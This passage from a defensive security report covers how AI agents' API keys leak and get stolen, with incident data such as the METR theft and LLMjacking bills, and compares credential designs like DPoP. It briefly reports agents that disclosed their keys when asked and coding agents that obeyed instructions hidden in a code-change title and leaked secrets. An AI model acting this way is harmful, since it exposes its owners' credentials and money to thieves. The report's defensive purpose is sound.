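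A developer can sign an Agent Card, but the signature isn't proof of possession. It is the same at every download, so anyone can copy a signed card and publish it elsewhere. This does little harm by itself, because the signature also covers the agent's address. An unaltered copy still directs callers to the genuine agent, and changing the address invalidates the signature, though only callers that check it will notice. The signature doesn't authenticate the agent that is calling, and Ghumare adds that it doesn't show whether the organization behind the card deserves trust.

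For long tasks, the caller can also give the other agent an address for progress updates and a bearer secret that it must present when sending them. Ghumare advises using a different secret for each such arrangement. Someone who copies one can then fake updates about only that task.

The arrangement most like a prox card system can arise when an agent finds halfway through a task that it needs another credential. Suppose a travel agent delegates a booking to a flight agent, which delegates the payment to a payment agent. If the payment agent needs access to the customer's account, A2A lets it pause the task and pass a request back up the chain. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* advises that the payment agent receive the credential directly, over a separate secure channel.

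If the agents have agreed to send credentials inside their A2A messages instead, every agent along the way can read them. A bearer token for the customer's account would pass through the flight agent, which would hold a working copy of a credential it didn't need. The specification recommends binding each credential to the agent that asked for it and encrypting sensitive contents so that only that agent can read them, but it does not require either.

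## Finding where an agent's key can be read

A thief can guess a prox card's number but has to read a well-made API key to get it. The table compares blind guessing at a building with 1,000 valid cards and at a service with a billion valid keys. The guessing speed in the last column is unrealistically high.

| | 26-bit card | Random 128-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| Possible values | 2²⁴, or about 1.68 × 10⁷ | 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
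| Valid values | 1,000 | 1 billion |
| Tries per second | 1 | 1 trillion |
| Average time to the first hit | about 4.7 hours | about 11 billion years |

An attacker who already knows the building's facility code would need only about a minute. Nothing similar narrows down a random key. (Not every key is random, though. Some software comes with a default administrator key, which an attacker can look up in the manual.)

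A prox card transmits its number to any reader that powers it, whereas TLS normally hides an API key from eavesdroppers on the network. The key is therefore normally exposed only where someone stores, handles or receives it, and a defender can check those places one by one.

### Configuration files and environment variables

An agent's program needs its key each time it starts, and it usually gets it from a configuration file or an environment variable. *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, reports that many MCP setups keep long-lived API keys in plain text, often in files that every user account on the machine can read. Examples include setups with the official MCP servers for GitLab, Postgres and Google Maps. On a Mac, any account could read the settings file of Anthropic's Claude Desktop, including any keys in it.

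A community-built server for the design tool Figma saved the user's token in a file that other accounts on the computer could read and, on some machines, change. An attacker who could change the file could replace the token with one for their own Figma account, and the victim might then save confidential designs to that account.

These are individual examples, so they don't show what share of installations is exposed. But the Astrix study suggests that about half of MCP servers use a static key, and whoever runs one of those servers has to store the key somewhere.

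A reviewer can find the file that each program reads its keys from and check who has permission to open it. The reviewer can then check whether a backup tool copies the file to cloud storage, and whether a web server on the same machine would send it to anyone who asked. Tightening the file's permissions is only a temporary fix. Trail of Bits recommends moving keys into the operating system's credential store, such as the macOS keychain, which encrypts them automatically.

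An environment variable isn't necessarily safer. Its value often comes from a configuration file, and programs normally pass their environment to any program they start. If a coding agent runs a project's test script, the script may be able to read the agent's keys. A defender can check which keys the script could take by listing the names of the variables it receives, without printing their values.

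### Public code

Configuration files often sit in the same folder as a project's code, and developers sometimes publish both. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked credentials, reports in *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) that it found 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits (saved changes to code) made in 2025. That was 34% more than the year before.

The number of commits grew even faster, by 43%, so the number of leaked secrets per commit fell by about 6%. But leaked secrets for AI services rose by 81%, to 1,275,105, well ahead of the growth in commits.

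GitGuardian also found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files, of which 2,117 (8.8%) still worked. The true number is probably higher, because some types, such as private keys and custom tokens, can't be tested automatically. Secrets end up in these files partly because popular setup guides tell users to put the key directly in the file.

Secrets leaked in 3.2% of the commits that developers made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, compared with 1.5% of public commits in general. This doesn't show that the agent caused the leaks. People who use it may start more new projects, which need more new keys, and a person still decides what to publish.

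Private code is more likely than public code to contain secrets. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026), an overview of the same research, reports at least one secret in 32.2% of internal repositories and 5.6% of public ones. An intruder who gets into a company's private code can therefore expect to find keys soon.

A defender should scan a repository's whole history, because Git keeps old versions of a file after someone deletes the key from the current one. Scanning each commit before it leaves the developer's machine is even better. If a key has already been public, it is safest to assume that someone copied it.

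LiteLLM is a program that forwards requests to many AI providers. In May 2026, the company behind it accidentally published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal tool for running agents, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). The company noticed and removed the file but didn't revoke the key. In October, an attacker used the key to get into the tool and took a token that controlled all of LiteLLM's code repositories. The attacker then released a version of LiteLLM that stole its users' credentials. People downloaded that version about 49,000 times in the roughly two hours before it disappeared.

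Many others leave exposed keys working. When GitGuardian retested secrets that had been valid in 2022, more than 64% still worked in January 2026.

### The model's context

The model doesn't need to read a key, but people put keys in the conversation anyway. Trail of Bits describes one MCP tool, Superargs, that openly supports this. The user types a credential into the chat, and the model passes it to the tool server. The program sends the key to the model's provider with the rest of the conversation, and a malicious tool server may be able to take it from the conversation history.

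The model can also repeat text from its input, including a key. *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Consume AI Credits Worth About $600,000* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a theft from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in which an agent revealed its key when asked.

An agent that can fetch its key can leak it, even if the key was kept out of the conversation. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) summarizes a 2026 incident called Comment and Control, in which several coding agents followed instructions in the title of a proposed code change and leaked secrets from their environment through the site that hosted the code.

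Keys in prompts can also leak on the provider's side. Between July and November 2026, the security firm Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services, each containing decoy credentials and unique web addresses. BagheeraAltered (2026) reports in *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* that outsiders later visited the addresses and used the decoy credentials for Amazon's cloud. Dragos found evidence of break-ins at providers, and of companies on model marketplaces reading customers' prompts without authorization. The experiment doesn't estimate how often this happens to ordinary customers.

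A defender can search system prompts, tool descriptions and saved conversations for keys. They can also replace the real key with a dummy and ask the agent to reveal it. If the agent does, the design needs to change, because an instruction to keep the key secret is a weak barrier. A refusal is little evidence that the key is safe, since the next person may ask differently.

### Logs and tool outputs

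A key that a user types once can stay in a log for months. Trail of Bits found that Cursor and Windsurf, two AI coding programs, kept conversation logs that any account on the machine could read.

Keys also get into logs without anyone typing them. Suppose a billing agent can't reach the invoice server and opens the configuration file to find out why. The tool that reads the file returns its full contents, including the key, to the model's context, and the program writes the exchange to its log. An error message that quotes the failed request can also put the key in the context and the log.

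A company may also send its logs to a monitoring service, and a developer may paste the relevant lines into a support ticket. GitGuardian found that about 28% of the leaks it examined occurred entirely outside code repositories, in places such as the messaging service Slack and the ticket system Jira. People often share credentials there while trying to fix something urgently. These leaks were 13 percentage points more likely to be critical than leaks in code.

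The most direct check is to give the agent a dummy key, let it do a day's ordinary work with a few deliberately triggered failures, and search every log and tool output for that key. The search should include encoded forms of the key. For example, HTTP's Basic scheme encodes a password before sending it, so a search for the original string would miss it, but a thief could easily decode it.

### Other programs on the same machine

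A program that runs under the same user account as the agent can usually read the same files. In 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular JavaScript build tool. Ganesan reports that these versions collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developer machines. They searched for secrets partly by using AI command-line tools that the developers had already installed. An agent with access to a developer's files can therefore help a thief find keys unrelated to the agent.

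The Shai-Hulud worm of 2025 and 2026 spread through stolen credentials. It stole developers' tokens for GitHub and for npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages, and used them to publish infected versions of packages the victims maintained. This let it reach the developers who installed those packages. The tokens were long-lived and worked from any machine.

This danger is greater for keys than for door cards. A copied key can lead to a server or a package that exposes many more keys, as happened at LiteLLM. A copied prox card lets a thief open the doors on that card's list, but it doesn't help them copy another card.

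GitGuardian analysed data from 6,943 machines infected by a second wave of the worm. It found 33,185 different secrets in 294,842 places, or about nine places per secret on average. Someone who deletes a key from one file has probably left other copies behind. Of the infected machines, 3,869 held ten secrets or fewer and 405 held more than a hundred.

Servers that build and test software automatically made up 59% of the infected machines, so these figures describe such servers at least as much as the typical developer's workstation, which is how the company presents them. A defender who inspected only laptops would have missed most of the infected machines.

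Users sometimes install the malware that steals their keys themselves. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a campaign of about 7,600 fraudulent GitHub repositories that spread malware. More than 800 of them posed as MCP servers or other add-ons for agents.

The first step in checking a machine is to list the secrets on it and identify which ones the agent needs. The second is to list the other programs that run under the same account, including packages the agent may install on its own. Running the agent under a separate account, with only its own keys, keeps ordinary programs in each account from reading the other's files, but it won't stop malware that has gained administrator rights.

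### The receiving server

A valid certificate doesn't show that a server's operator is honest, or that nobody has broken in. Whoever controls the server can take a bearer key sent to it and use that key anywhere else that accepts it.

Suppose a developer gives a tool server a GitHub personal access token so that the server can summarize one project. If the token covers all of the developer's projects, the server's operator can use it to read the others directly from GitHub. GitHub's records would show the developer's own token being used. A key that works only at the server that receives it doesn't carry this risk, and some tokens specify the one server that should accept them.

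An AI gateway is a server that holds a company's keys for several AI providers and forwards each request to whichever one is needed, so an intruder can collect all the keys in one place. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes Microsoft's findings on attackers who exploited exposed LiteLLM gateways and harvested credentials.

For each key, a defender should write down every server that receives it and every service that accepts it. A server that receives a key that also works elsewhere should get its own key with a narrower scope. The defender should also confirm that the agent's program refuses to connect when the certificate check fails, since developers sometimes turn the check off during testing and forget to turn it back on.

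For gateways, the company also needs to check from outside its network that strangers can't reach the administration pages. Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* also recommends setting alerts at the AI provider for unfamiliar network addresses and sudden jumps in spending. A thief will normally use the key from somewhere other than the gateway, so the gateway's logs may not record that use.

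### Automated searches for AI keys

Evidence from the autumn of 2026 mostly supports the prediction that finding keys to copy would get cheaper and take less skill.

Amazon runs a network of decoy servers called MadPot. According to Moses, Amazon's chief information security officer, some of them posed as AI model services between October 3 and November 5, 2026. Criminals had adopted ARTEX, an open-source program that uses AI agents to test networks for weaknesses, and its agents sent requests to the decoys. The agents treated the decoys as their model provider, so they included their working memory in each request.

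Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026) describes Amazon's findings about a campaign in which AI agents searched the internet for exposed gateways and similar AI software, took the providers' keys, tested them and pooled the ones that worked. The stolen keys were then used to pay for the models that ran the search. Most of the weaknesses were ordinary, such as default passwords and administration pages without a login.

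The captured records cover hundreds of targets, but they are the agents' own notes, so they are better evidence of what the attackers tried than of how many owners lost a key.

The agents rated keys that had been public for more than 30 days as low-value. This seems to conflict with GitGuardian's finding that most of the secrets that worked in 2022 still work. The reason may be that an AI key often has a balance or spending limit, which the first few thieves use up, whereas any number of thieves can share a database password.

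The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) supports the prediction about skill. It warns that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against many targets at once. Its developer released ARTEX in July 2026 and withdrew it on October 8, after reports of abuse. By then other people had made copies, and a commercial version existed. In early November, researchers counted more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet. The withdrawal seems to have achieved little, like HID's letter to IOActive in 2007.

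Pogorelec reports that the security company Bitsight, which followed 16 underground forums from February to August 2026, found a seller offering an automated hacking tool that runs on stolen OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keys. The keys' owners therefore pay for attacks on other people. The seller claimed 1,072 findings on 199 machines, which Bitsight couldn't verify. The advertisement suggests that the seller expects to find buyers, but it is poor evidence that the tool works.

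The searches have also become faster. *AWS誘捕系統實測 AI Agent不到13分鐘狂飆94項入侵指令* (林, 2026) gives Amazon's figures for attacks on weaknesses in AI software. The median time before such an attack reached a new decoy fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026. Hits on the decoys rose from about 689,000 to 6.2 million between the first and third quarters of 2026. The hits are harder to interpret, because one attacker can cause thousands of them and the total depends on which decoys Amazon runs. They also include attacks unrelated to keys.

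An attacker can use a key within seconds of getting it. In one test, Amazon set up a decoy MCP server with a tool that appeared to supply cloud credentials. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an attacking agent picked out this tool 348 milliseconds after reading the descriptions and had tried the credentials within ten seconds.

hrbrmstr (2026), in *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, saw much the same on a small set of decoy servers. Over six days an automated search took 53 decoy credentials for Amazon's cloud, and it tried to use them on Amazon's AI service within ten seconds of each theft. This fits the first prediction from the card's history: one reading was enough.

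(Amazon's cloud credentials are not actually bearer keys, because the program signs each request with a secret that it doesn't send. That doesn't help when the thief reads the secret itself in a file.)

If these times are typical, an attacker could find an exposed key in under two hours and use it seconds later. A weekly scan for leaked keys would usually come too late, which is a good reason to check files before they go online.

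Defenders can also put a decoy credential in a configuration file, beside the real ones, and set it to send an alert when someone tries it. No program needs the decoy, so any attempt to use it means that someone has read the file. The absence of an alert is weaker evidence that nobody has, because a thief may recognize the decoy or take only the real key beside it.

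## Estimating the loss from one copied key

An attacker can start using an agent's key seconds after reading it. How much this costs the owner depends on what the key permits and how long the copy works:

loss ≤ *r* × min(*E*, *R*)

Here *r* is the most harm a thief can do per hour with the key, *E* is the number of hours until the key expires, and *R* is the number of hours until someone revokes it. Suppose a thief can spend up to $200 an hour with a key that expires in 30 days, and the owner revokes it after three days, or 72 hours. The loss is at most 72 × $200 = $14,400. If the key had expired after one hour, the loss would have been at most $200.

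A spending limit also caps the loss. If the provider disables the key at $500 but takes ten minutes to count the charges, the loss can't exceed $500 plus ten minutes of spending, or about $533.

The bound suits harm that builds up over time, such as charges, fraudulent payments or spam. It is much less useful for data theft. If a key can read 5,000 customer records and the server returns 100 a second, the thief can copy them all in 50 seconds, and it hardly matters whether the owner revokes the key an hour or a month later. The bound also covers only one key, so it leaves out anything the thief gains by using that key to find others, as happened at LiteLLM.

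### What the key permits

A key's scope determines which kinds of harm are possible, and it can grow without any change to the key itself. Developers often put Google keys for services such as Maps in the public code of web pages. These keys worked much like staff numbers, identifying the project without giving access to anything sensitive. But if someone later switched on Gemini, Google's AI model, in the same project, the old key silently gained access to it, and anyone who copied the key could run Gemini at the owner's expense, as Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) explains. The firm found 2,863 such keys on the public internet, according to Techzine's *Misused Gemini API key results in sky high AI costs for startup*. In June 2026, Gemini began refusing keys that their owners had not restricted to particular services.

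*r* is hard to estimate from the owner's usual bill. In February 2026, a thief used a Google Cloud key belonging to a three-developer firm in Mexico that normally spent about $180 a month. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* reports charges of $82,314.44 in 48 hours. Techzine, relaying a report by The Register, dates them to February 11 and 12. Both articles rely on what one of the developers wrote on Reddit.

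The "455x spike" that Tom's Hardware mentions compares two days of theft with a month of ordinary use. Average daily charges rose about 6,900-fold, from $6 to $41,157. Google's support staff replied that customers are responsible for protecting their own keys, and indicated that the charges would probably stand.

Thieves have a reason to spend this fast, because they can sell the access. A thief may have little use for half a million requests, but a reseller's customers can use them all. Google Cloud's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes this trade; "LLMjacking" means running language models on someone else's account. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that one reseller offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month, and that a single victim company bore almost $1 million in costs.

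A rate limit reduces *r* directly. *Unexpected Gemini API Billing Spike*, a post on Google's developer forum, reports that someone used the poster's key to make over a billion requests in about a month. Google's servers refused 99% of them with the error code for too many requests, and the other 1% cost $6,909. If the servers had accepted every request at the same average price, the bill would have been about $690,000. This estimate is probably too high, since the thief's software may have been retrying failed requests.

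A spending cap limits the total, unlike a budget alert, which sends an email and lets the spending continue. The Mexican firm's developer called for a separate spending cap on each API. A month later, Stephen and Babar (2026), in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*, announced monthly caps for each project. The caps take effect about ten minutes late, and the customer pays for anything spent in that time. At the February thief's average rate of spending, ten minutes cost $286, so with a cap of $250 a month the firm would have owed roughly $540.

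Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes some limits that matter during a theft:

- Each cap covers one service in one project. A thief whose credential works for other services can go on spending there.
- The cap resets on the first of the month. A theft that runs from March 20 to April 10 can use up two months' caps.
- If someone lifts a cap during the month to get the service working again, it won't trigger again that month unless they also raise the amount. A team that assumes a busy week caused the stoppage can therefore remove its own protection.

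Caps on the services a company already uses may also not cover the service a thief chooses. Sugue reports that in several incidents the attackers used stolen credentials to switch on AI services that the victim had never used. These credentials were for the company's whole cloud account, so they permitted far more than a key for one model would. One attacker also kept creating and deleting short-lived accounts inside the victim's cloud. Revoking the first stolen credential may not stop such an attacker, so the bound should cover the time until the defender has removed every credential the attacker created.

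### How long the copy works

A copied key works until it expires or the owner notices the theft and revokes it. Revoking a key can take seconds, as it does at OpenAI, but noticing the theft usually takes much longer, even for owners who have set up alerts.

In *Unexpected €54k billing spike in 13 hours*, the developer zanbezi reports a bill of more than €54,000 on a project that had an €80 budget alert and an alert for unusual costs. Both alerts arrived a few hours late. At the average rate of this theft, charges reach €80 in just over a minute. Costs stood at around €28,000 when the team reacted, and the rest appeared later because cost reports lag behind use. An owner who checks the billing page during a theft may therefore see only half the charges.

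This theft happened overnight. A small team with nobody on call should assume that *R* is at least a night, and probably a long weekend. If a thief can spend €4,000 an hour, the loss over a 60-hour weekend is €240,000.

Providers can sometimes react faster than owners. *~$6,000 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle* (2026), another post on Google's forum, describes a project that had been idle since November 2025. On April 28, 2026, someone used its key to run up about $6,000 in roughly 40 minutes, and Google's automated systems suspended the project shortly afterwards. The jump from zero was probably easy to detect, but the same charges would have been harder to spot in the account of a customer who spends $6,000 every hour.

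Sharing a key can also slow the last step. If five agents use one key, revoking it stops all five, so someone may want to find out what will break first. At $1,715 an hour, the February thief's average, a two-hour meeting about this adds $3,430 to the loss.

### METR's three weeks

METR is the evaluation organization whose agent revealed its key when asked. Its own account, METR (2026), gives enough detail to test the bound.

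In March 2026, a METR researcher was running agents on a personal server rented from Amazon. The server held an API key for METR's account for publicly available models. Visitors were supposed to log in through Google, but the app, largely written by AI, had a flaw that silently turned the login off, so anyone on the internet could reach the app for several days. An attacker asked an agent for its API key and got it. The attacker also installed an SSH key, which allows remote login, to keep access to the server.

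Over the next three weeks, the attacker used credits with a commercial value of about $600,000. METR did not lose that money, because the model's developer had given it the credits for free, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. A customer with an ordinary paid account would have been billed for the same use.

Spending $600,000 over 21 days averages about $28,600 a day, or $1,190 an hour. METR gives no daily figures, so the attacker may have spent much faster at times.

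METR gives three reasons for not noticing:

1. Its evaluations use very large volumes of model output. Staff were used to seeing strange errors, including rate-limit errors that didn't reflect high use.
2. Its internal dashboard did not show all users the requests that had run into rate limits.
3. It wasn't paying for the credits, so no budget ran out. At the time, it also had no way to put a spending limit on a key like this one.

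Anyone who checked the Mexican firm's spending in time would have seen it jump from $6 a day to $41,157, but METR's ordinary work partly hid the theft. Heavy users generally need high limits, which raise *r*, and their ordinary traffic makes a thief harder to spot, which raises *R*. Relying on unusual volume as the only alarm is therefore risky for organizations with large AI budgets.

METR's restrictions on scope did work. The researcher had no access to sensitive data, and the key covered only public models. METR and its security consultant found no compromise beyond the one stolen key. If the server had held one of METR's keys to unreleased models or to models without the usual safeguards, the loss could have been much worse than $600,000 in credits.

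Most of the three weeks passed before staff realized that the extra use was not part of an evaluation. They then traced it to the server. METR revoked all of the researcher's access, shut the server down, replaced every credential on it and wiped the researcher's laptop.

Afterwards, METR added spending alerts to keys where it could, began monitoring for unusual key use, and removed alerts that weren't useful. It also made credentials expire sooner and narrowed some permissions. Researchers now need a security review before putting an application online, and METR clarified its rules on keeping its credentials on outside machines. Such a review might have prevented the theft, since the incident began with a broken login page.

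### What would have reduced METR's loss

A one-hour token seems to solve the problem. At the average speed, a thief with only a copied token would have spent at most $1,190 before it expired. But thieves can go faster than METR's did:

| Theft | Reported charges | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2026 | about $600,000 in three weeks | $1,190 |
| Mexican firm, February 2026 | $82,314 in 48 hours | $1,715 |
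| zanbezi's project | over €54,000 in 13 hours | over €4,150 |
| Idle project, April 2026 | about $6,000 in 40 minutes | $9,000 |

Owners tend to report thefts that shocked them, so these speeds are probably higher than usual. But they show that a stolen token valid for one hour can cost its owner thousands of dollars. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Mandiant, Google's incident response business, has seen fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day, an average of more than $4,160 an hour.

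The SSH key is a bigger problem for this solution, because an attacker who could log in to the server could probably have read each new token as it arrived. Three weeks is 504 hours, and 504 hourly tokens at $1,190 each come to the same $600,000 loss.

The attacker could not have used a key-bound token on another machine without the private key. If that key had been in an ordinary file on the server, the agent might have disclosed it too, or the attacker could have logged in and copied it. If it had been in hardware that signs requests but never releases the key, the attacker could still have sent requests through the server, but only until the server was shut down. A copied API key keeps working elsewhere until someone revokes it.

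The provider enforces a spending cap wherever the requests come from. Suppose METR had been able to give this server its own key with a cap of $1,000 a month, enforced with a ten-minute delay. At the average rate of spending, the attacker would have reached the cap in about 50 minutes and spent another $200 before it took effect. A theft that ran into a second month would have doubled the loss to about $2,400.

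| Change | Thief has only the copied credential | Thief can also log in to the server |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour token | up to $1,190 | up to $600,000 |
| Key-bound token, private key in hardware | nothing | up to $600,000, but shutting down the server ends it |
| Cap of $1,000 a month | about $1,200 a month | about $1,200 a month |
| Noticing after one day and revoking the key | about $28,600 | more, unless METR also shuts out the attacker |

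All of these figures use the average speed, and the last column assumes that the attacker makes full use of the server.

The cap looks best in the table, but only because the server has its own key. A cap on METR's whole account would have had to be high enough to allow its evaluations. If METR normally used $20,000 a day and had set a daily cap of $30,000, a thief could have taken $10,000 a day without reaching the cap, or $210,000 in three weeks. A cap also doesn't protect data, and a thief who reaches it stops the owner's agents too. A defender would do best to give each agent a separate key with a low cap, and to treat an unexpected stoppage as a possible theft.

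METR was right to deal with the server as well as the key. If it had only replaced the key, the attacker could have read the new one from the same server.

### Revoking access to doors and services

A copied prox card also works until someone cancels it, so the same bound applies to doors. The main difference is in *r*, because someone has to carry the copied card to the building for each visit and can use it at only one door at a time, perhaps in front of a camera. A single visit can still do serious harm.

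A thief on another continent can use a copied API key. In one incident Sugue describes, attackers made more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours, an average of more than 17 a second.

In June 2026, the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group that publishes login standards, released a survey with HID of 500 IT and security managers in five countries, all at organizations with at least 150 employees. Of these managers, 94% were confident that their organization could revoke all of a departing employee's physical and digital access within 24 hours. But 35% had experienced delays or failures in doing so in the past two years, including 43% of those in the public sector.

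If both percentages cover all the respondents, at least 29% must have been confident despite a recent delay or failure. Those answers can be consistent, because a large employer may have handled hundreds of departures and been late with one, or may have fixed the problem since. HID sells access management systems, so it benefits if customers worry about the gap.

The survey asked about people who leave, which is easier to handle than a copied key because the employer usually knows the date in advance and has a name to look up. Even a planned departure can mean cancelling access in several places, since 59% of the organizations run three or more separate systems for credentials and authentication. When someone copies an agent's key, there is no departure date, and the key may not be listed under any employee.

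A 24-hour target may be adequate for most doors, but it is slow for a key that can spend money. At METR's average, 24 hours cost $28,600, and the Mexican firm's thief spent $41,157 in the same time. An organization can measure part of its own delay by revoking an agent's key in a planned exercise and timing how long staff take to find every program that used it and restore the agent with a new key. The estimate of *R* also needs to include the time a real theft would go unnoticed, which the exercise doesn't measure.

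## Choosing a credential that proves possession without revealing the key

An owner who revokes a stolen key quickly still loses whatever the thief took before then. A credential that proves possession without revealing the key can make a stolen copy partly or wholly useless from the start, depending on what the thief copied. The options range from changing a setting to adding new hardware, and one agent can combine several.

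Most of these mechanisms come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards as numbered documents called RFCs. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is a guide to applying these mechanisms to agents, written by engineers from Amazon, OpenAI, Okta and three other companies. It describes static API keys as "an antipattern for agent identity", partly because they are hard to replace.

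### Tokens that expire sooner

A service that already issues OAuth tokens may be able to shorten their life just by changing a setting. At the average rate of spending in the METR theft, a thief could spend at most about $99 with a copied five-minute token, compared with $1,190 for a one-hour token. But an agent that runs all day has to fetch 288 five-minute tokens instead of 24 one-hour tokens, and it stops working if the authorization server is down for much longer than five minutes.

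The program also has to present a credential to get each new token. If that credential is a permanent client secret, a thief can copy it and keep fetching tokens. Kasselman and colleagues therefore rule out static client secrets at this step. Shortening token lifetimes alone suits services that support nothing stronger, and it helps most when the longer-lived credential is stored more safely than the tokens.

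### Tokens for one service or one transaction

RFC 8707 lets a program name the service it wants to call when it requests a token. The authorization server records that service in the token as its audience, and any other service should refuse the token. If a billing agent sends such a token to a dishonest invoice server, the server's operator can't use it at the payroll service. But someone who copies the token from the invoice server's log can still use it at the invoice server.

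An agent with 12 tools now needs 12 tokens, and each service has to check the audience. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, call this "prohibitively cumbersome for many deployments". But they were arguing for their own alternative, and MCP now requires the check on servers that use its authorization, so it can't be impractical for newer systems. Audience restriction is most useful when an agent sends tokens to servers run by outsiders.

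A token can be restricted further. A service often consists of many small programs that pass a request along, and any of them might write the access token to a log or crash dump. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that when a request enters the service, the service exchange the access token for a transaction token, which works only inside the service and only for the details it was issued with. Someone who finds a transaction token for a $500 payment to Ann can't use it to pay her $5,000. The specification for transaction tokens is still a draft.

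### Tokens bound to a client certificate

RFC 8705 describes how to tie an access token to the certificate of the program that requested it. The program connects by mutual TLS, and the authorization server records a hash of the program's certificate with the token. When the program later uses the token, the service checks that hash against the certificate on the current connection, so a thief who has only the token can't pass the check.

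Fett and colleagues acknowledge that methods built into TLS can protect whole messages against alteration and replay, which their own method does not do. But a company's load balancer often ends the TLS connection and forwards the request over a new one, so the service behind it doesn't see the agent's certificate. The company then has to check the certificate at the load balancer or pass the result on safely.

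Someone also has to issue and renew the certificates, so this option works best for a company's own agents and services, especially where a service mesh (software that manages connections between a company's programs) already handles certificates. It is a poor fit for agents that run in a web browser, because browsers make client certificates awkward to use.

### DPoP, message by message

DPoP stands for Demonstrating Proof of Possession. It puts the proof in the request instead of the connection, so a proxy can pass it along. Suppose a billing agent wants to read invoices:

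1. **Key pair.** The agent's program generates a private key and a public key. It never sends the private key.
2. **Token request.** The program asks the authorization server for a token and attaches a proof. This is a short signed statement containing the public key, the request's method (such as GET or POST), the address, the time and a random identifier.
3. **Binding.** The authorization server checks the signature and hashes the public key. It ties this hash, called a thumbprint, to the access token, often by writing it into the token itself.
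4. **Use.** The program sends the token to the invoice service with a new proof. This one has its own method, address, time and identifier, and also a hash of the token.
5. **Check.** The invoice service verifies the signature with the public key in the proof. It confirms that this key's thumbprint matches the one tied to the token, that the method, address and token hash are right, and that the proof is recent.
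6. **Nonce (optional).** The service can refuse the request and return a nonce. The program signs a new proof that includes it and tries again.

The thumbprint stops a thief who has only the token. Anyone can generate a key pair and sign a valid proof, but the thief's public key will have a different thumbprint.

| What the thief sends | Result |
|---|---|
| The token alone | refused, because there is no proof |
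| The token and a proof signed with the thief's own key | refused, because the thumbprints differ |
| The token and an old proof copied from a log | refused if the proof has expired or the service remembers its identifier |
| The token, to a service that doesn't know about DPoP | probably accepted as an ordinary bearer token |

The last row matters during any gradual upgrade. Older services ignore the parts of a token they don't recognize. Fett and colleagues treat this as a convenience because it lets a program use one type of token with both old and new services. But a thief can also use a stolen token at any service that ignores the binding, so a bound token gives full protection only when every service that accepts it checks the binding. A service that supports both bound and bearer tokens must refuse a bound token that arrives as a bearer token.

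DPoP also protects refresh tokens for programs that can't keep a client secret, such as those on users' machines. An authorization server can bind the refresh token to the program's key and still issue ordinary access tokens. A thief who copies both tokens can then use the access token only until it expires, and the services that accept it don't have to change.

DPoP's main drawback is that both the program and the service need development work. The program must sign a fresh proof for every request, including retries, and the service must check it. DPoP suits agents that call outside services through proxies, and programs on users' machines, which often have protected storage for a key.

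### When a proof is not a challenge

Without the optional nonce, the program sets everything in the proof, including the time, so the service can verify that someone signed it with the right key but not when they signed it.

Fett and colleagues describe how a bank employee could make future-dated proofs on a bank computer and copy them to another machine, then use them there without the private key and outside the bank's audit controls. An intruder who briefly controls an agent could do the same. If the agent's token lasts 30 days, the intruder needs 43,200 proofs to send one request a minute until it expires, and a computer can sign that many quickly. If the token lasts an hour, 60 proofs are enough, but they won't work with the next token because each contains a hash of the token it was made for. Fett and colleagues therefore advise against long-lived tokens where the service doesn't use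 nonces.

A server nonce closes this gap because the intruder can't predict it, and proofs prepared in advance stop working when the service changes it. This resembles a textbook challenge-response, except that a service may accept the same DPoP nonce many times. The service prevents replay by remembering each proof's identifier and refusing it a second time. That may be hard for a large service spread over many machines, because a copied proof can reach a machine that has no record of the first use. The service can then fall back on accepting each proof for only a few seconds or minutes.

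The nonce costs one extra exchange at the start. After that, the service can send each new nonce along with an ordinary response.

A DPoP proof also covers less of the request than the signature in a classic challenge might, because it leaves out the body and anything after the question mark in the address. If the agent requests "/invoices?id=12", the same proof is also valid for "/invoices?id=13". TLS normally prevents changes to the request in transit, but a malicious proxy that decrypts the traffic could change the number and forward the proof. For high-value requests, Kasselman and colleagues describe an alternative, HTTP Message Signatures, in which the program also signs the full path and a hash of the body.

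### A flawed cipher and a shared master key

HID's iCLASS card, a successor to the prox card, used cryptography between card and reader, so an attacker could no longer clone it just by recording one exchange. Its security still failed, for two reasons that also apply to agents' credentials.

First, iCLASS used a proprietary cipher, and researchers found flaws in it. DPoP instead requires a publicly registered signature algorithm, and a service must reject a proof that names "none" as its algorithm. Customers who buy an agent credential with a secret signing method take the same risk that HID's customers took with iCLASS.

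The second was where the keys were kept. Many iCLASS readers shared one master key, so an attacker who obtained it from one reader could attack cards at many other sites. A DPoP service stores only public keys, which would not help a thief. But a company can recreate the problem on the agents' side by, for example, building one software image with a private key inside and starting 200 agents from it. Anyone who copied the key from one agent could then impersonate all 200.

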